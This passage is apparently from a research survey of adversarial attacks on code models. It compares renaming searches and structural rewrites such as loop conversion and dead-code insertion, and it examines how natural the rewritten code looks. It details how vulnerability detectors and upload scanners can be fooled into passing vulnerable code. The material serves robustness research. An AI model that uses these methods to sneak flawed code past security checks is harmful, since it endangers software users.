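One reason is that most attacks stop at their first success but use their full query limit when they fail. If an attack has a limit of 3,000 queries and succeeds on 90% of inputs after 100 queries each, it averages 390 queries per input. Another attack with the same limit that succeeds on 20% of inputs after 50 queries each averages 2,410, even though its successes take half as many queries. This is also why the four renaming attacks needed fewer queries for summarization, where they succeeded more often.

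The attacks also choose from different candidate names. MHM and WIR-Random could use names unrelated to the program, and Du and colleagues found that these made the code less natural. ALERT had to choose names that suited the context. The table therefore compares complete attacks and cannot show which search algorithm is best.

### Seven searches on the same names

Wen, Hu and colleagues, in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, separated the search from the names. Their evaluation appeared online in 2025 and in print in January 2026, but it mainly targets the older models CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. The four tasks are vulnerability detection, clone detection, and identifying a program's author and the programming problem it solves.

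They ran seven searches on each of three pools of candidate names. The first pool contained the 30 names closest to the original name, as in ALERT. The second contained random strings, and the third contained the 90 names that least changed an embedding of the whole program. PWVS is a greedy search that recalculates each variable's effect after every replacement. The search labelled CodeAttack adapts Jha and Reddy's attack and limits how much the program may change. The table shows averages over all models and tasks.

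| Search | Success, similar names | Queries, similar names | Success, random strings | Success, names chosen by whole program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.14% | 24,916 | 45.68% | 50.98% |
| Beam of width two | 46.10% | 43,919 | 47.09% | 52.32% |
| PWVS | 46.13% | 31,404 | 46.17% | 51.81% |
| RNNS | 45.76% | 26,303 | 45.62% | 51.70% |
| CodeAttack | 46.03% | 134,595 | 23.56% | 50.37% |
| Genetic algorithm | 49.28% | 155,205 | 53.22% | 53.52% |
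| MHM | 38.00% | 177,469 | 45.60% | 37.16% |

With similar names, five of the seven searches fall within one percentage point of each other. The genetic algorithm gains about four points over greedy search but uses six times as many queries. Almost all of this gain comes from GraphCodeBERT, where the genetic algorithm averaged 52.88% and greedy search 40.44%. On CodeBERT and CodeT5, the two were within 0.1 points of each other. Wen and colleagues recommend greedy search when queries are limited, and their figures support this.

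MHM was the most successful attack in Du and colleagues' comparison, but here it came last with similar names, seven points behind greedy search. With random strings, it matched greedy search. Much of its earlier lead may therefore have come from the names it could use.

Variable order made surprisingly little difference to the search. With similar names, beam search reached 46.10% when it ranked variables by hiding them and 45.88% when it took them in random order. Ranking mainly saved queries, since random order needed 17% more.

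Combining two different searches helped much more than refining one. On vulnerability detection, beam search alone succeeded in 67.09% of cases and MHM alone in 65.95% with the names chosen by whole program, but at least one of the two succeeded in 85.17%. However, the attacker has to run both searches.

The query counts are useful only for comparisons within this evaluation. Greedy search averaged 17,796 queries per successful attack on CodeBERT for vulnerability detection. At 30 names per variable, a single pass would make that many queries only on a function with almost 600 variables. Wen and colleagues must therefore count queries differently from Du and colleagues, or their implementation repeats many queries.

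ADVSEL improves attacks with less computation than a more elaborate search would need. Sun and colleagues added it to three attacks and tested them on five code models and four tasks. It cut queries by 34.98% to 42.91% and reduced success rates by only 0.62% to 0.70%. Running time fell less, by about 21%, probably because the proxy models take time to run. They compared each attack with its own unfiltered version, so differences between the attacks' candidate pools cannot explain the savings.

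### Rankings that change with the pool

The effect of the candidate pool is especially clear for clone detection. Three publications report results for MHM and ALERT on CodeBERT, all using a version of BigCloneBench with 90,102 training and 4,000 test examples.

| Comparison | Names available to MHM | MHM | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* | The same as ALERT | 20.05% | 27.79% |
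| Du and colleagues | Random names | 47.13% | 14.48% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,500 words from a fixed dictionary | 39.66% | 28.67% |

ALERT outperforms MHM only when both attacks use the same names. Its success rate varies by a factor of two across the three comparisons, although it never took its names from MHM's pool. Differences between fine-tuned copies of CodeBERT or between implementations may explain this variation, and either could also affect the ranking of two attacks that perform similarly.

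RNNS had a higher success rate than MHM and ALERT on all 18 models Zhang and colleagues tested, and used the fewest queries on eight. On CodeBERT trained on Devign, it reached 69.18% with 588 queries, compared with 52.29% and 1,080 for ALERT. But it could also choose from a much larger pool of names. When Zhang and colleagues removed its limits on similarity and length without changing the search, its success rate against CodeBERT on authorship attribution rose from 73.39% to 91.74%, and the average number of queries fell from 1,030 to 448.

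A fairer test gave the same candidate names to RNNS and to particle swarm optimization, which moves a group of candidate solutions towards the best ones found so far. On Devign, particle swarm optimization reached 63.63% with 3,945 queries, while RNNS scored higher with fewer queries. RNNS and greedy search scored similarly in Wen and colleagues' evaluation, but this does not contradict the result because their version, as they describe it, uses RNNS to rank the variables and then picks names greedily, without predicting a search point.

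Wen and colleagues' preference for names chosen by whole program has a similar weakness. That pool kept 90 names per variable, while the pool of similar names kept only 30, so some of the improvement may come from having more names to try.

The ranking of BeamAttack and ALERT is also unsettled. Du and colleagues found BeamAttack ahead in every experiment. *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* reports that, in experiments on nine models, ITGen's success rate was on average 47.98% higher than ALERT's and 69.70% higher than BeamAttack's, in relative terms. The larger gain over BeamAttack suggests that ALERT outperformed BeamAttack in those experiments.

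To rank the attacks reliably, researchers would need to test them all on the same fine-tuned model, with the same names and the same set of query limits, and report success at each limit. An attacker restricted to 200 queries per program might do best with a greedy search, whereas a company testing its own model could use 3,000 and run several searches in turn.

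## Attacks that rewrite the structure of a program

An attacker can also leave the names alone and change the program's structure. Sometimes one such change is enough to change a model's prediction. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving CodeGPTSensor, which classifies code as written by a person or by a language model. CodeGPTSensor correctly classified a short Java method as machine-written with 99.99% confidence, but replacing the method's `for` loop with a `while` loop led it to classify the method as human-written with 99.90% confidence.

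### The main rewrites

| Rewrite | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loop conversion | `for (i = 0; i < n; i++) f(i);` | `i = 0; while (i < n) { f(i); i++; }` |
| Branch inversion | `if (ok) a(); else b();` | `if (!ok) b(); else a();` |
| Statement reordering | `x = 1; y = 2;` | `y = 2; x = 1;` |
| Dead code | `return x;` | `if (0) { x = 7; } return x;` |
| Splitting an expression | `return x + y;` | `int t = x + y; return t;` |
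| Merging expressions | `int t = x + y; return t;` | `return x + y;` |
| Extra nesting | `if (c) f();` | `if (c) { if (1) { f(); } }` |

*AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 rewrites for C and C++, most of them structural. At least three, as printed, can change what a program does. One turns `if (c)` into a `switch` that runs the same branch only when `c` equals 1, so a condition such as `flags & 4`, which can equal 4, would run the wrong branch. The reverse rewrite, from `switch` to `if`, runs the code meant for 1 when the value is 2. A third adds an empty `case 0:` above `case 1:` without a `break`, so the value 0 also runs the code meant for 1.

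### Why order and place matter

When an attacker renames variables, the list of variables stays the same throughout the search, and renaming `len` before `buf` gives the same program as renaming `buf` first. A structural rewrite can change which rewrites are possible next. For example, splitting `if ((x + y) * z > t)` creates a new statement, `tmp = x + y;`, which the attacker can then move. Some rewrites undo each other, and others, such as adding nesting, can be repeated indefinitely.

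The attacker must also choose where to insert code, which makes the attack harder. A function with 20 statements in a row has 21 gaps where dead code could go, so an attacker with 50 snippets to choose from has 21 × 50 = 1,050 ways to insert one. If each snippet is a single statement, the second insertion has 22 gaps and 22 × 50 = 1,100 options, which gives 1,050 × 1,100, or about 1.2 million, ways to make two insertions one after the other. A ranking of the best places made at the start can also go out of date as the code changes.

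Search methods designed for renaming don't always work for structural changes. Yin and colleagues' genetic algorithm uses renaming and structural changes as mutations, but applies crossover only to names. Crossover works for names because all variants of a program share the same list of original variables, while two programs with different loops and branches have no matching parts of this kind.

### Fixed rules and mined patterns

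The simplest way to generate rewrites is with handwritten rules. CARROT, an attack that can rename variables or insert dead code, puts the dead code under conditions that are never true, such as `if(false)` or `while(false)`. Handwritten rules are easy to check but do not adapt to the target model.

GraphCodeAttack, from Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, finds its dead code by studying the model's own predictions. It first runs the model on a collection of programs and converts each program into a syntax tree, which shows how its statements and expressions fit together. It then looks for fragments of these trees that are common in programs with one predicted label and rare in those with the other. Each fragment *P* has a penalty:

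penalty(*P*) = *a*₀ × *a*₁ + *b*₀ × *b*₁

Here *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the numbers of programs with each predicted label that contain *P*, and *b*₀ and *b*₁ are the numbers that lack it. The penalty counts the pairs of differently labelled programs that both contain *P* or both lack it. Suppose the model labels 100 functions "vulnerable" and 100 "not vulnerable". A fragment that occurs in 10 of the "vulnerable" functions and 80 of the others has a penalty of 10 × 80 + 90 × 20 = 2,600, while one that occurs in 50 of each has a penalty of 5,000. The mining algorithm prefers fragments with low penalties.

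The attack then proceeds greedily:

1. Delete each statement in turn and query the target model. The statement whose removal lowers the model's confidence most marks the place to attack.
2. Choose a missing fragment that is likely to change the prediction. A decision tree, trained to predict the target's answers from the fragments a program contains, provides the estimate.
3. Insert the fragment as dead code, with gaps for names and values. A separate copy of CodeBERT fills the gaps.
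4. If the code parses, query the target. Repeat until the prediction changes or the queries run out.

| Task | Target model | GraphCodeAttack | CARROT (random renaming) | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 61.2% | 48.5% | 33.7% |
| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 84.1% | 59.8% | 61.5% |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 77.4% | 62.0% | 53.6% |
| Vulnerability detection | GraphCodeBERT | 79.9% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
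| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 40.1% | 10.8% | 27.3% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 5.3% | 10.2% | 8.0% |

GraphCodeAttack did best in five of the six comparisons but came last on clone detection with GraphCodeBERT. Nguyen and colleagues point out that GraphCodeBERT attends explicitly to variables, which should make renaming more effective against it. GraphCodeAttack's edits are also large because it inserts dead code. In vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, the inserted tokens averaged 57% of the function's length, whereas ALERT changed 13% of the tokens. Some of GraphCodeAttack's advantage may come from the amount of text it adds rather than from its choice of fragments.

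### Borrowing from a program with another label

CODA, the attack introduced earlier from *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, makes a program look more like programs with a different label. It works as follows:

1. Find the model's second most probable label for the program. Sample 256 training programs that have this label and that the model classifies correctly.
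2. Keep the 64 most similar to the program under attack. CODA hides all identifiers for this comparison, so that it depends on structure.
3. Count the structures in these reference programs and rewrite the program to match. If they contain 30 `while` loops and 10 `for` loops, each `for` loop becomes a `while` loop with probability 30/40, or 75%.
4. Generate 64 such variants and keep the one most similar to the references.
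5. Replace identifiers with names from the references, starting with the pairs closest in meaning. Query the model after each renaming and stop when the label changes.

In one example, CodeBERT correctly classified a C function as a sorting routine with 96.52% confidence. CODA then changed the function to resemble a reference program that tested whether a number's digits form a palindrome. It converted the function's `for` loops to `while` loops and renamed its parameters `t` and `len`, as in the reference program. CodeBERT then classified the function as a palindrome test with 90.88% confidence.

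CODA has 20 structural rules, which cover loops, branches, arithmetic shorthand such as `i += 1`, and the use of variables for constants. Across five classification tasks, it succeeded on 73.04% of inputs against CodeBERT, compared with 42.94% for CARROT and 38.48% for ALERT. It also used fewer queries than either. However, it takes its reference programs from the target's training data, which an outside attacker may not have. It also needs labels, so it doesn't apply to summarization.

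### Strike's two stages

Strike, the attack by Duan and colleagues, asks a language model to write rewrites for the particular program under attack. It tries to lower a score, which is the target's confidence in the correct label or, for a summary, its BLEU-4. The structural stage has three rounds: inserting dead code, replacing control structures and reordering statements. Each round starts from the best program found so far and works like this:

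1. Split the program into small blocks with a parser. Depending on the round, a block is a group of simple statements or a control structure such as a loop. Where control structures are nested, use only the innermost.
2. Ask OpenChat-3.5, an open language model, for ten versions of a block. In the dead-code round, the prompt asks for one to four harmless lines that look like a developer's temporary checks.
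3. Discard duplicates and versions that don't parse. Keep the five whose embeddings are closest to the original block.
4. Put candidates back into the full program and query the target with three of them. If one succeeds, stop the attack.
5. If the best candidate lowers the score, adopt it and try up to three further rewrites of the new program.
6. If no candidate lowers the score, try a fresh batch. After two failed batches in a row, reduce the batch size by one. The round ends after two failed batches of a single candidate.

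With these settings, a round that never improves the score tries only 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12 programs. Strike also sent the language model an average of 3.7 requests per function in vulnerability detection and 5.4 per program in clone detection.

If the structural stage fails, Strike renames identifiers in the best program it has found so far. It samples 256 programs from public data, keeps the 32 least similar to the input and collects their identifiers. CODA, by contrast, chooses similar programs. For each identifier in the input, the candidates are the 30 collected names closest to it. At each step, the greedy search described earlier queries the model with every candidate for every identifier not yet renamed. A function with ten identifiers needs 300 queries for the first step alone, so renaming probably accounts for most of the 1,505 queries that Strike averaged on CodeBERT in vulnerability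 detection.

The table gives average success rates over CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5.

| Attack | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 35.50% | 98.54% | 73.51% |
| CODA | 24.55% | 93.32% | Not applicable |
| ITGen | 20.65% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ALERT | 17.85% | 61.10% | 48.44% |
| BeamAttack | 14.16% | Not tested | 37.26% |

The 61.10% figure for ALERT looks like a small error, since its rates on the three models average 63.10%. The table has gaps because ITGen's public code handles only clone detection and BeamAttack's lacks a tool for preparing the vulnerability data.

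Clone detection is the most informative of the three tasks. The target models classified more than 96% of the original pairs correctly, so few of the successful attacks can have merely overturned a lucky guess. Strike's success rate on this task was 11 percentage points higher than CODA's, although CODA and ITGen used fewer queries. The rates near 100% in vulnerability detection mean less because of the low clean accuracy discussed earlier. Low clean accuracy also makes the results on newer targets less informative. Strike succeeded on 99.96% of functions against Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and CODA on 96.18%, but the model's clean accuracy was only 61.86%.

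A newer language model did not consistently improve the rewrites. When Duan and colleagues replaced OpenChat-3.5 with GPT-5-nano, attack success rates on CodeBERT fell by up to one percentage point. On CodeGPT, the rate rose from 66.31% to 70.97% for summarization but fell from 98.82% to 91.54% for vulnerability detection, where the search also used far fewer queries.

### Alternating between names and structure

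Strike finishes its structural changes before it renames anything, whereas *HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), an attack on vulnerability detectors, can switch back and forth between the two. Its renaming search uses particle swarm optimization, in which each "particle" is a version of the program with its own set of new names. A particle's names change based on its previous direction, its own best version so far, and the whole swarm's best version so far. If a particle has renamed `copied` to `read_bytes` but its own best version used `total_read`, it becomes more likely to return to `total_read`.

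HogVul's structural search uses fixed rules. It picks a type of structure with a probability that depends on how often the type occurs, and gives control structures 1.8 times the weight of others. In a function with two loops and five eligible non-control structures, it would pick a loop with probability 42% (3.6/8.6), compared with 29% (2/7) without the extra weight. It then hides parts of the code to find where the model is most sensitive, and makes the change there. If the model's confidence stops falling for a set number of rounds, HogVul switches between changing names and changing structure, and continues from the best program found so far.

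Yang and colleagues compared HogVul with ALERT, which only renames, and DIP, which only inserts dead code. These are the average success rates over CodeT5, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT:

| Dataset | HogVul | ALERT | DIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 92.9% | 79.6% | 54.1% |
| DiverseVul | 86.3% | 50.3% | 67.3% |
| BigVul | 83.4% | 53.4% | 65.3% |

DiverseVul and BigVul are collections of vulnerable and non-vulnerable C and C++ functions from hundreds of open-source projects. Renaming was more effective than inserting dead code on Devign but less effective on the other two datasets. HogVul's attack success rate averaged 87.5% over the nine combinations of dataset and model, about 26 points above ALERT and 25 above DIP. It also had the most success per query in six of the nine. The comparison leaves out CODA, which also changes both names and structure, so it doesn't show that alternating between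 the two is better than making the structural changes first.

### Giving a language model rules to follow

AdvCodeGen, by Jung and colleagues, combines fixed rules with a language model. A parser finds where each of 19 rewrites could apply, the system picks one of the applicable rewrites at random, and GPT-4o-mini carries it out. The system applies up to four rewrites in sequence. The test set contained 862 vulnerable functions from BigVul and Devign after near-duplicates were removed. An attack counted as successful only if it made the detector classify a vulnerable function as harmless.

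Across six detectors and both datasets, AdvCodeGen succeeded in 51.18% of cases, compared with 16.64% for CODA and 16.09% for ALERT. Its highest rates were 81.51% on BigVul, against StarCoder2, and 60.25% on Devign, against CodeGen2.5. Asking GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the code without any rules gave 33.94%, and telling it to evade a detector gave 30.21%. The rules therefore raised the same model's success rate by about 17 points.

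AdvCodeGen's large lead over the older attacks is less convincing. Following earlier work, Jung and colleagues limited the older attacks to 40 steps, with up to five candidates per token at each step. They gave AdvCodeGen four steps, which change about as many tokens as 40 steps of the older attacks. Under these conditions, ALERT fooled CodeBERT on 2.54% of the BigVul functions, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 56.02% for the same attack, model and dataset. Differences in the test functions and fine-tuned models may also contribute to this gap, but ALERT clearly performed far below its best. AdvCodeGen's success rate may also be somewhat too high, because 11 of 160 C++ programs in a separate check failed their tests after four rewrites.

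Adding redundant brackets to an expression, as in `(x + (y * z))`, fooled CodeT5 on 54.09% of eligible BigVul functions but only 2.47% of eligible Devign functions. The edit is trivial, so the BigVul detector may be reacting to something all the rewrites have in common, such as the way GPT-4o-mini formats code, rather than to the brackets. Asking GPT-4o-mini to return each function unchanged would test this.

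GraphCodeBERT appeared to resist structural changes. On BigVul, AdvCodeGen fooled it in 14.37% of cases, while ALERT, which renames identifiers, fooled it in 52.07%. Jung and colleagues suggest that its data-flow input protects it from structural edits but makes it more sensitive to names. However, their copy of GraphCodeBERT detected only 45% of the vulnerable BigVul functions before any attack, compared with about 89% for CodeBERT, so the two models' results come from quite different sets of functions. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, inserting dead code alone fooled GraphCodeBERT on 56.00% of BigVul functions, almost exactly as often as renaming did.

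### How much the structural changes add

The best evidence comes from experiments that remove one part of an attack. The figures below are averages over three target models and all the tasks in each evaluation. CODA was evaluated on five tasks and Strike on three, so the columns are not comparable.

| Version | CODA's evaluation | Strike's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 72.5% | 69.2% |
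| Without structural rewrites | 58.6% | 54.9% |
| Without renaming | 33.2% | 31.9% |
| ALERT, for comparison | 42.1% | 43.1% |

For both CODA and Strike, adding structural rewrites to a renaming-only attack gained about 14 points, while adding renaming to a structure-only attack gained 37 to 39. With renaming alone, CODA beat ALERT by 17 points and Strike beat it by 12. Roughly half of each attack's lead over ALERT therefore comes from how it chooses names.

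CODA selects its structural variants by their similarity to the reference programs, without querying the target, so the 14 points can't be explained by the structural stage giving the attacker more programs to try. When CODA's rules were chosen at random, the average success rate was 61.0%, only about two points higher than with no structural rewrites, and almost all of that gain came from CodeT5. Changing the structure helped mainly when it made the program resemble those with another label. The choice of reference programs mattered even more, since replacing them with random training programs cut the success rate to 29.0%.

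The effect of the search budget is harder to isolate for Strike. Duan and colleagues tried larger candidate pools and wider searches in clone detection with CodeBERT. These raised the number of queries by two to four times in some cases but barely improved success, which suggests that the structural rewrites contribute something that more searching does not. But they made these changes to the complete attack. A stricter test would give the renaming-only version more names and as many queries as the complete attack.

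## Whether rewritten code looks natural, and to whom

A rewrite can preserve a program's behaviour and still look strange. Researchers often require adversarial code to be natural, but they use the word for four different properties:

| Meaning of "natural" | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Low surprise to a language model | Perplexity, calculated from the probability the model gives each token |
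| Closeness to the original | Share of names or tokens changed, edit distance, similarity of embeddings |
| Names that fit their role | A judgement of each name against what the variable does |
| Acceptance by a human reader | Ratings or, more directly, a decision to accept or reject the code |

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* illustrates the problem with a C function from Devign:

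```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

A fine-tuned CodeBERT classified this function correctly, but gave the wrong label when MHM renamed the parameter `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler` and when ALERT renamed it to `queue`. The long name suggests a routine that handles commands, but the parameter holds data. `queue` fits better, since a queue also stores data and can be empty.

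A new name can be spelled much like the original and still fit badly. In an example from Du and colleagues, BeamAttack renamed `param`, which holds data from a web cookie, to `ram`. This change takes only two deletions, compared with four edits to turn `buffer` into `queue`, but `ram` suggests memory. A common name can also be wrong. In `if (x > max) max = x;`, a language model may well assign `min` a reasonable probability in place of `max`, because both words are common in such code. But `min` would suggest to a human reader the opposite of what the line does.

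Readers may accept code that they would not write themselves. *NatGVD* describes a study in which ten people with computing backgrounds looked at examples of structural rewrites. All ten found them natural, but four said they would not split a condition or turn a `while` loop into a `for` loop in their own code.

### How ALERT builds its candidate pool

ALERT tries to find names that suit the surrounding code and resemble the original name:

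1. A tokenizer splits the name into pieces. For example, `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`.
2. The pre-trained model from which the target was made, CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT, predicts likely replacements for each piece from the surrounding code. This is the same task as filling in hidden tokens during training.
3. ALERT puts the new pieces into the code, and the model computes an embedding for each. ALERT joins these into one vector *a* and compares it with the vector *b* for the original name, using cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
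4. Out of 60 candidates for each occurrence of a variable, ALERT keeps the 30 most similar.
5. It merges the candidates from all occurrences and removes duplicates, keywords and invalid names.

The second step favours low surprise and the fourth favours closeness to the original, but neither checks whether a name describes what the variable does. The vectors also depend on the surrounding code, so two quite different names in the same place can have similar vectors.

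Replacing the pieces of a name separately can produce a name that isn't a word. BeamAttack, which ranks its candidates in the same way, renamed `foundit` to `foundait`.

### Three studies with human raters

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* had four programmers with at least four years' experience judge ALERT's variable names. The programmers compared 100 short C functions with versions produced by ALERT, by MHM with random names, and by MHM with names from ALERT's pool. They saw the changed names highlighted but were not told which attack had chosen them. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning."

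ALERT's average naturalness score was 3.95. The paper gives MHM's average as 2.18 in the introduction and 1.86 in the results, both far below ALERT's. When MHM used names from ALERT's pool, it scored only slightly lower than ALERT, so the pool accounts for most of the difference.

Because the statement combines two questions, a programmer who thought `queue` looked natural but changed the meaning had to express both opinions in one score. The sample may also have favoured ALERT, since it contained only functions of up to 200 tokens on which all three attacks had succeeded. Functions this easy to attack may need fewer or milder renamings than usual.

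Two later studies followed a similar design:

| Attack under study | Raters | Material | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 4 | 100 functions, three versions of each | Natural name and same meaning, in one score | ALERT 3.95, MHM 1.86 or 2.18 |
| CODA | 4 | 450 pairs | Natural changes and same meaning, in one score | CODA and ALERT about 4.50, CARROT 2.94 |
| Strike | 12 | 330 pairs | Naturalness in context and similarity, separately | Strike high on both, CODA lower on both |

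The 450 pairs in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* came from five tasks and three target models. The paper assumes that structural rewrites, such as exchanging `for` and `while` loops, do not make code less natural, and applies them freely before it restricts the choice of names. The ratings cover each rewritten program as a whole, so they do not test this assumption separately. The four people in the *NatGVD* study would not write such a loop conversion, which suggests that the assumption is only partly true.

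Duan and colleagues had more raters, and each scored every pair. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.679, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is just above 0.667, the usual minimum for drawing tentative conclusions.

CODA matched ALERT in its creators' study but did worse than the other attacks in the study by Duan and colleagues. They suggest that CODA disrupts a program by inserting blocks of code from programs with a different label. This doesn't fit CODA's published description, which says that CODA borrows names from those programs and uses their structure only as a guide for rewriting loops, branches and arithmetic.

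Ratings also depend on how researchers phrase the question. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) asked whether adversarial code written by GPT-4 appeared human-written, and the raters judged every renaming plausible. That test is easier to pass than one that asks whether a name suits its role, because people also choose bad names.

### Measuring how much changed

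Du and colleagues compared attacks without human raters, using four measures:

- the identifier change rate, which is the share of identifiers that the attack renamed
- the token change rate, which is the share of all tokens that it changed
- the average edit distance, which is the number of character edits needed to turn the old tokens into the new ones
- the average code similarity, which is the cosine similarity between CodeBERT's embeddings of the two programs

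The small function above shows how differently these measures treat the same pair of renamings:

| | `queue` | `qmp_async_cmd_handler` |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers renamed | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens changed | 2 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| Character edits, both occurrences | 8 | 38 |

The first two measures cannot distinguish a reasonable name from an absurd one. Edit distance can in this example, but it would also score `ram` as a better replacement for `param` than a longer name with the right meaning.

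Embedding similarity favours attacks that use similar embeddings to choose replacement names, as ALERT does. It also varies little with the size of an edit. In Duan and colleagues' experiments on clone detection, Strike, which can insert and reorder whole lines, averaged 96.80% similarity, and ALERT, which only renames variables, averaged 96.45%.

With these measures, Du and colleagues found a trade-off between success and naturalness. MHM and WIR-Random had the highest average success rates, but they changed the largest shares of identifiers and tokens, needed the most character edits and had the lowest embedding similarity. ALERT had the best average on every measure except the token change rate, where ACCENT did better.

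Natural names are a subset of all valid names, so if the search is exhaustive, restricting an attack to natural names can make it less successful but never more. The comparison does not show how much the restriction reduces success, because the attacks also use different search methods.

Experiments that keep the search fixed have mixed results on how much requiring natural-looking code reduces an attack's success. Wen and colleagues' greedy search was almost as successful with similar names as with random strings, but Zhang and colleagues' attack on authorship attribution was much more successful without its limits on similarity and length.

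A better search can also raise success without making the code less natural. BeamAttack succeeded more often than ALERT in all of Du and colleagues' experiments while renaming a smaller share of identifiers, 8.16% compared with 10.71%. Embedding similarity was almost the same, at 0.9871 and 0.9861, and BeamAttack made slightly more character edits.

### GPT-4 as a judge of names

In *Evaluate-and-Purify*, Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rate the output of four attacks on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART. For each example, GPT-4 received the original and the renamed code and gave a score from 1 to 5, based on whether each new name matched its role and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen it. Six people with at least three years of programming experience scored a test set drawn from the same examples.

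| Attack | GPT-4's average score | Same score from GPT-4 and human | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamAttack | 2.33 | 57% | 97% |
| ALERT | 1.94 | 49% | 90% |
| WIR-Random | 1.18 | 82% | 100% |
| MHM | 1.16 | 86% | 100% |

As in the earlier studies, random names ranked as less natural, but ALERT's scores were much lower this time. The people in this study must have given ALERT low scores too. Their scores differed from GPT-4's by exactly one point in 41% of cases and by at most four points in another 10%. If the test set was typical, their average for ALERT was therefore at most 2.75 (GPT-4's average of 1.94, plus 0.41 and 0.40), compared with 3.95 and about 4.50 in the two earlier studies.

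The choice of programs may explain part of this gap, since Mu and colleagues did not restrict themselves to short functions on which every attack had succeeded. The prompt could also lower the scores GPT-4 gives, because it states that the second version is adversarial. A useful control would use the same prompt with harmless renamings made by developers.

GPT-4 gave 75% to 97% of MHM's examples a score of 1, depending on the task and model, so a person who always answered 1 would have agreed with it about as often as the human raters did. For ALERT, always answering 2 would have matched GPT-4 30% to 49% of the time. The high rates of agreement support a low average score for these attacks, but they are weak evidence that GPT-4 can identify the more natural of two ALERT examples.

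Mu and colleagues also trained a smaller model to imitate GPT-4's scores and compared it with the automatic measures. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of the examples matched the human ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation.

| Measure | Sense of "natural" | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Low surprise | −0.06 |
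| Identifier change rate | Closeness | −0.19 |
| Token change rate | Closeness | −0.31 |
| Edit distance | Closeness | −0.47 |
| Embedding similarity | Closeness | 0.46 |
| Imitation of GPT-4 | Mainly fit with the role | 0.67 |

Perplexity had almost no relation to the human scores. For a program of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, it is

exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Suppose a function has 100 tokens and a perplexity of 3, and a renaming lowers the probability of four of those tokens from 0.5 to 0.05. The perplexity rises only to about 3.3 (3 × 10^0.04). Two ordinary functions can easily differ by more than that, which hides the effect of a bad name. Comparing each rewrite's perplexity with that of its original would be a fairer test of this measure.

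The imitation model had an advantage over the other measures because it had learned the same scoring scheme that the human raters used. Its correlation also covers all four attacks together, so part of it comes simply from ranking ALERT's names above MHM's.

### Does an adversarial example have to look natural?

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* argues that naturalness is a basic requirement. Its main argument, with the unstated steps filled in, runs as follows:

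1. An adversarial example does harm only if it gets into a codebase.
2. People review code before it gets in.
3. Reviewers reject code with unsuitable names.
4. An adversarial example with unsuitable names therefore does no harm, so an attack must avoid such names.

For the third premise, the paper cites earlier research on the Eclipse and Mozilla projects and gives a figure of 21.7% for patches rejected because of bad identifier names or broken coding conventions. This figure only partly supports the premise, because it doesn't separate bad names from other breaches of convention.

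The paper also draws an analogy with image recognition, where attackers limit the change to each pixel so that people don't notice it and the picture still shows the same thing. In code, equivalence already keeps the correct answer the same, at least for tasks where that answer depends only on behaviour. The analogy therefore supports requiring naturalness only when someone might notice the change.

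The argument that rewritten code should look natural is strongest when a reviewer reads the code, but the kind of naturalness that matters depends on what the reviewer sees. If the function is new, the reviewer has no original to compare it with, so the names only have to fit the code, not stay close to earlier ones. In a patch to existing code, the reviewer sees every renamed line, and even five sensible new names may raise questions if the patch is supposed to fix something else.

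None of the three studies with human raters asked the raters whether they would accept the code into a project, and an average rating of 3.95 for a highlighted name cannot be converted into a rejection rate. A more direct experiment would give a mix of adversarial and ordinary patches to reviewers who did not know about the attack, and count how many of each they rejected. It should also count requests to rename variables, since renaming may undo the attack even if the reviewer suspects nothing.

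Suppose a software registry automatically scans every upload and publishes whatever the scanner classifies as harmless. No person reads the code before publication, so an out-of-place name like `qmp_async_cmd_handler` is as useful to the attacker as a natural one like `queue`. A successful attack can also keep people from looking later, because they may not investigate a file that raised no alarm.

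The registry could add a naturalness check, but ordinary code sometimes fails it too. Mu and colleagues ran their imitation model on 1,000 original functions from each task and counted scores of 2 or lower as signs of an attack. The model wrongly flagged 3.91% of the functions for vulnerability detection, 6.07% for clone detection and 9.47% for summarization. If 10 of 10,000 uploaded functions were adversarial, even the lowest rate would produce about 390 false alarms. Minified code, in which a tool has shortened the names to save space, would probably add more false alarms. The same model can also rename suspicious identifiers before the code reaches the scanner, so the registry doesn't have to reject the upload.

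When the aim is only to measure a model's reliance on names, nobody intends to put the rewritten code into a project. An absurd name can then expose reliance on surface cues as well as a natural one can, provided that the correct answer stays the same.

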